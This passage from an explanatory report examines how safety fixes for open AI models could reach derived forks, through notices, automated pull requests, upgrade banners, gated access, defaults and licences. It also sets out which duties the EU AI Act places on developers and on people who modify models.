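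The researchers excluded embedded devices, which made up over half of the vulnerable machines, because their owners probably had no way to patch them. The results apply only to people who could act and had a working contact address. In a later experiment on vulnerable web applications, only 5.8 per cent of 35,832 reports reached anyone. When an owner read a report, the chance of a repair was about 40 per cent. The wording of a notice will hardly matter if the maintainer abandoned the fork two years ago.

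*Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied a tougher approach, in which a network quarantines a vulnerable resource until its owner fixes it. A hub could similarly block downloads of a flawed fork until its maintainer updates it. Active maintainers would have a strong reason to respond. Abandoned forks would stay blocked, which would protect new users but break any software that still fetches them.

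Unlike notices, automatic pull requests include the change itself. In *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?*, Mirhosseini and Parnin compared 7,470 JavaScript projects. Some used a bot that opened a pull request whenever a library they relied on had a new version. Others displayed a badge that turned red when their libraries were out of date. Projects with the bot upgraded 1.6 times as often as projects with neither tool, and those with the badge 1.4 times as often.

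The tools may not have caused all of the improvement, because owners chose whether to use them, and more diligent owners may have been more likely to do so. Projects with either tool also had nearly twice as many GitHub stars, a measure of popularity, as projects without.

Even owners who had the bot merged only about a third of its requests. Many felt overwhelmed by notifications or worried that an upgrade would break something, and 24 per cent of automatic builds did fail after a version change. Maintainers accepted a smaller share of the safetensors requests, 13.9 per cent, but those often came from strangers, while the owners of the JavaScript projects had mostly opted in to the bot.

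A similar bot for models would have to do more than change a version number. It could build a re-based fork with the subtraction method that Lin and colleagues tested, test the fork's safety and skills, and submit it as a pull request. Nobody appears to have tried this. A badge would be simpler and could help a threshold cascade by showing maintainers which other forks had adopted the fix.

Hugging Face already shows an upgrade banner on an older model's page if the developer fills in the model-card field for a newer version. If several versions follow one another, the banner links to the latest. Few developers fill in the field, so Hugging Face staff have sometimes proposed the change for them. For example, davanstrien's *Expose metadata link to next version of the model* proposed linking an older Qwen model to Qwen2.5-72B, and the developer accepted.

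In *Optional*, Aarsen made the same offer to another developer, who also accepted. Aarsen noted, though, that some people prefer not to have the button. Their reluctance is understandable if the older model is still useful for some purposes. A separate field for safety problems would let a developer warn people about a flaw without implying that every old model is obsolete.

A banner also reaches only people who visit the page. The paralegal in the earlier example never visits it, and a script can download a model by name without loading it. Download software could read the same field and print a warning, which would reach many more of the people still downloading the old files. There seems to be no published trial of either kind of notice for models.

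### Gated access and default settings

Gated access requires people to accept conditions, and sometimes to share their details, before they can download a model. This could give the developer a list of people to contact when a fix comes out, but the list would be short. In the sample of popular models in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, gated ones received 3.6 per cent of downloads in 2025, and only a third of those downloads required people to share information about themselves. The list would also miss people who download an ungated copy from a repackager. No trial appears to have tested whether gating improves the uptake of fixes.

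Default settings require the least effort from users, who get the protection without doing anything. These settings suit fast-growing model families but do little for a finished fork whose maintainer has stopped using the software.

Developers who build on a library can also reverse its defaults for their own users, as Flair did with PyTorch's restricted loader. A library maker who wants a safer default to last therefore has to give these developers a workable alternative, such as a way to approve particular models without turning the protection off. No randomised trial seems to have compared defaults with notices or pull requests for model fixes, so the case for defaults rests on how they work and on a few examples.

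### Licences that change along the way

A developer could try to spread safety fixes through a licence that requires anyone who publishes a derived model to adopt them within, say, a month. This would work only if the terms reached the people further down the chain.

Laufer and colleagues checked 320,065 links between parent and child models and found that the child had a different licence in 15 per cent of them, or about 48,000. Most changes were from restrictive or commercial licences to looser ones. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the agreement, and it prohibits certain uses. When a child of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such terms.

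Laufer and colleagues suggest that the pull towards openness is stronger than the fear of legal action. Carelessness could explain some of the licence changes, since an uploader may pick a familiar licence without checking the parent's. Some changes will also be lawful, because a developer can release its own derived model under new terms. The 85 per cent of links with no change don't prove that people follow restrictive licences, because over 60 per cent of the licences reported on the hub are permissive and contain few restrictions to drop.

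More terms disappear when people build applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that 35.5 per cent of steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that licences written for AI survived only 4.2 per cent of such steps, and warns rights holders that "a restrictive license is not enforcement". An application's label may describe only its own code, with the model still under its original terms, so not every mismatch is a breach. Even so, someone who reads only that label would not learn of a duty to update.

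*Don't Trust the Label* recommends that Hugging Face and GitHub display the licences of a project's sources next to its own and warn about conflicts. The same display could show whether a model's parent has a safety fix that the model has not adopted. This would probably increase uptake more than a new licence clause, because it would reach maintainers who never read licences and would not require the developer to sue anyone.

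### What the rules require of people who modify models

The steps for uploaders in Hugging Face's documentation, such as linking a quantized copy to its parent or giving a new checkpoint its own repository, are only recommendations and conventions. None requires a maintainer to adopt someone else's fix.

The EU's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the provider. The law firm Freshfields explains that the provider is normally whoever develops a model and places it on the market, even if another party's repository hosts it. Hugging Face therefore doesn't become a model's provider just by hosting it.

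Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (its potential for large-scale harm). As a rule of thumb, a change counts as significant if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that even then, the modifier's duties cover only the modification.

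Very few forks come close to that limit. Suppose the developer of the general chat model trained it on 15 trillion tokens, and the legal-software company fine-tuned all of its weights on 100 million tokens of contracts. The computing needed to train a given model rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so the company used about 1/150,000 of the original computing. It would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach a third. Quantizing a model usually takes even less computing, so repackagers will almost never qualify, and neither will most people who remove refusals. The computing test is only indicative, so an edit that used little computing but greatly increased a powerful model's systemic risk might still count as a significant change.

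Orrick explains that for an original developer, however, the rules count its own later training, including fine-tuning, as part of the same model's life cycle, and this training never creates a new model. Publishing a corrected version therefore shouldn't bring a new set of duties, which removes one possible reason to delay a fix.

The EU AI Act normally requires model providers to give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand them. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence may be exempt from some duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk or models that the provider monetises, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. Collecting personal data in return for access counts as monetising a model unless the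 data serve only security purposes. A developer who requires contact details for access, so that it can send users safety notices, would therefore need to use those details only for security purposes to keep the exemption.

The EU gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Companies that build on a model can also complain to the office if they think the model's provider has breached its documentation or cybersecurity duties.

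Providers of many of the most copied parent models have more time to comply. If a model was on the market before 2 August 2025, its provider has until 2 August 2027, according to *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. These models include Qwen1.5, Llama 3.1 and FLUX.1-dev, which together have tens of thousands of derived models.

A separate ban took effect on 2 December 2026. 高 reports that it covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the people shown. The ban could affect some altered image models, but it applies to systems, so it is unclear how far it reaches someone who publishes only weights.

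The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team of that size could deal with a few dozen developers but could not individually examine the derived models, which number more than half a million.
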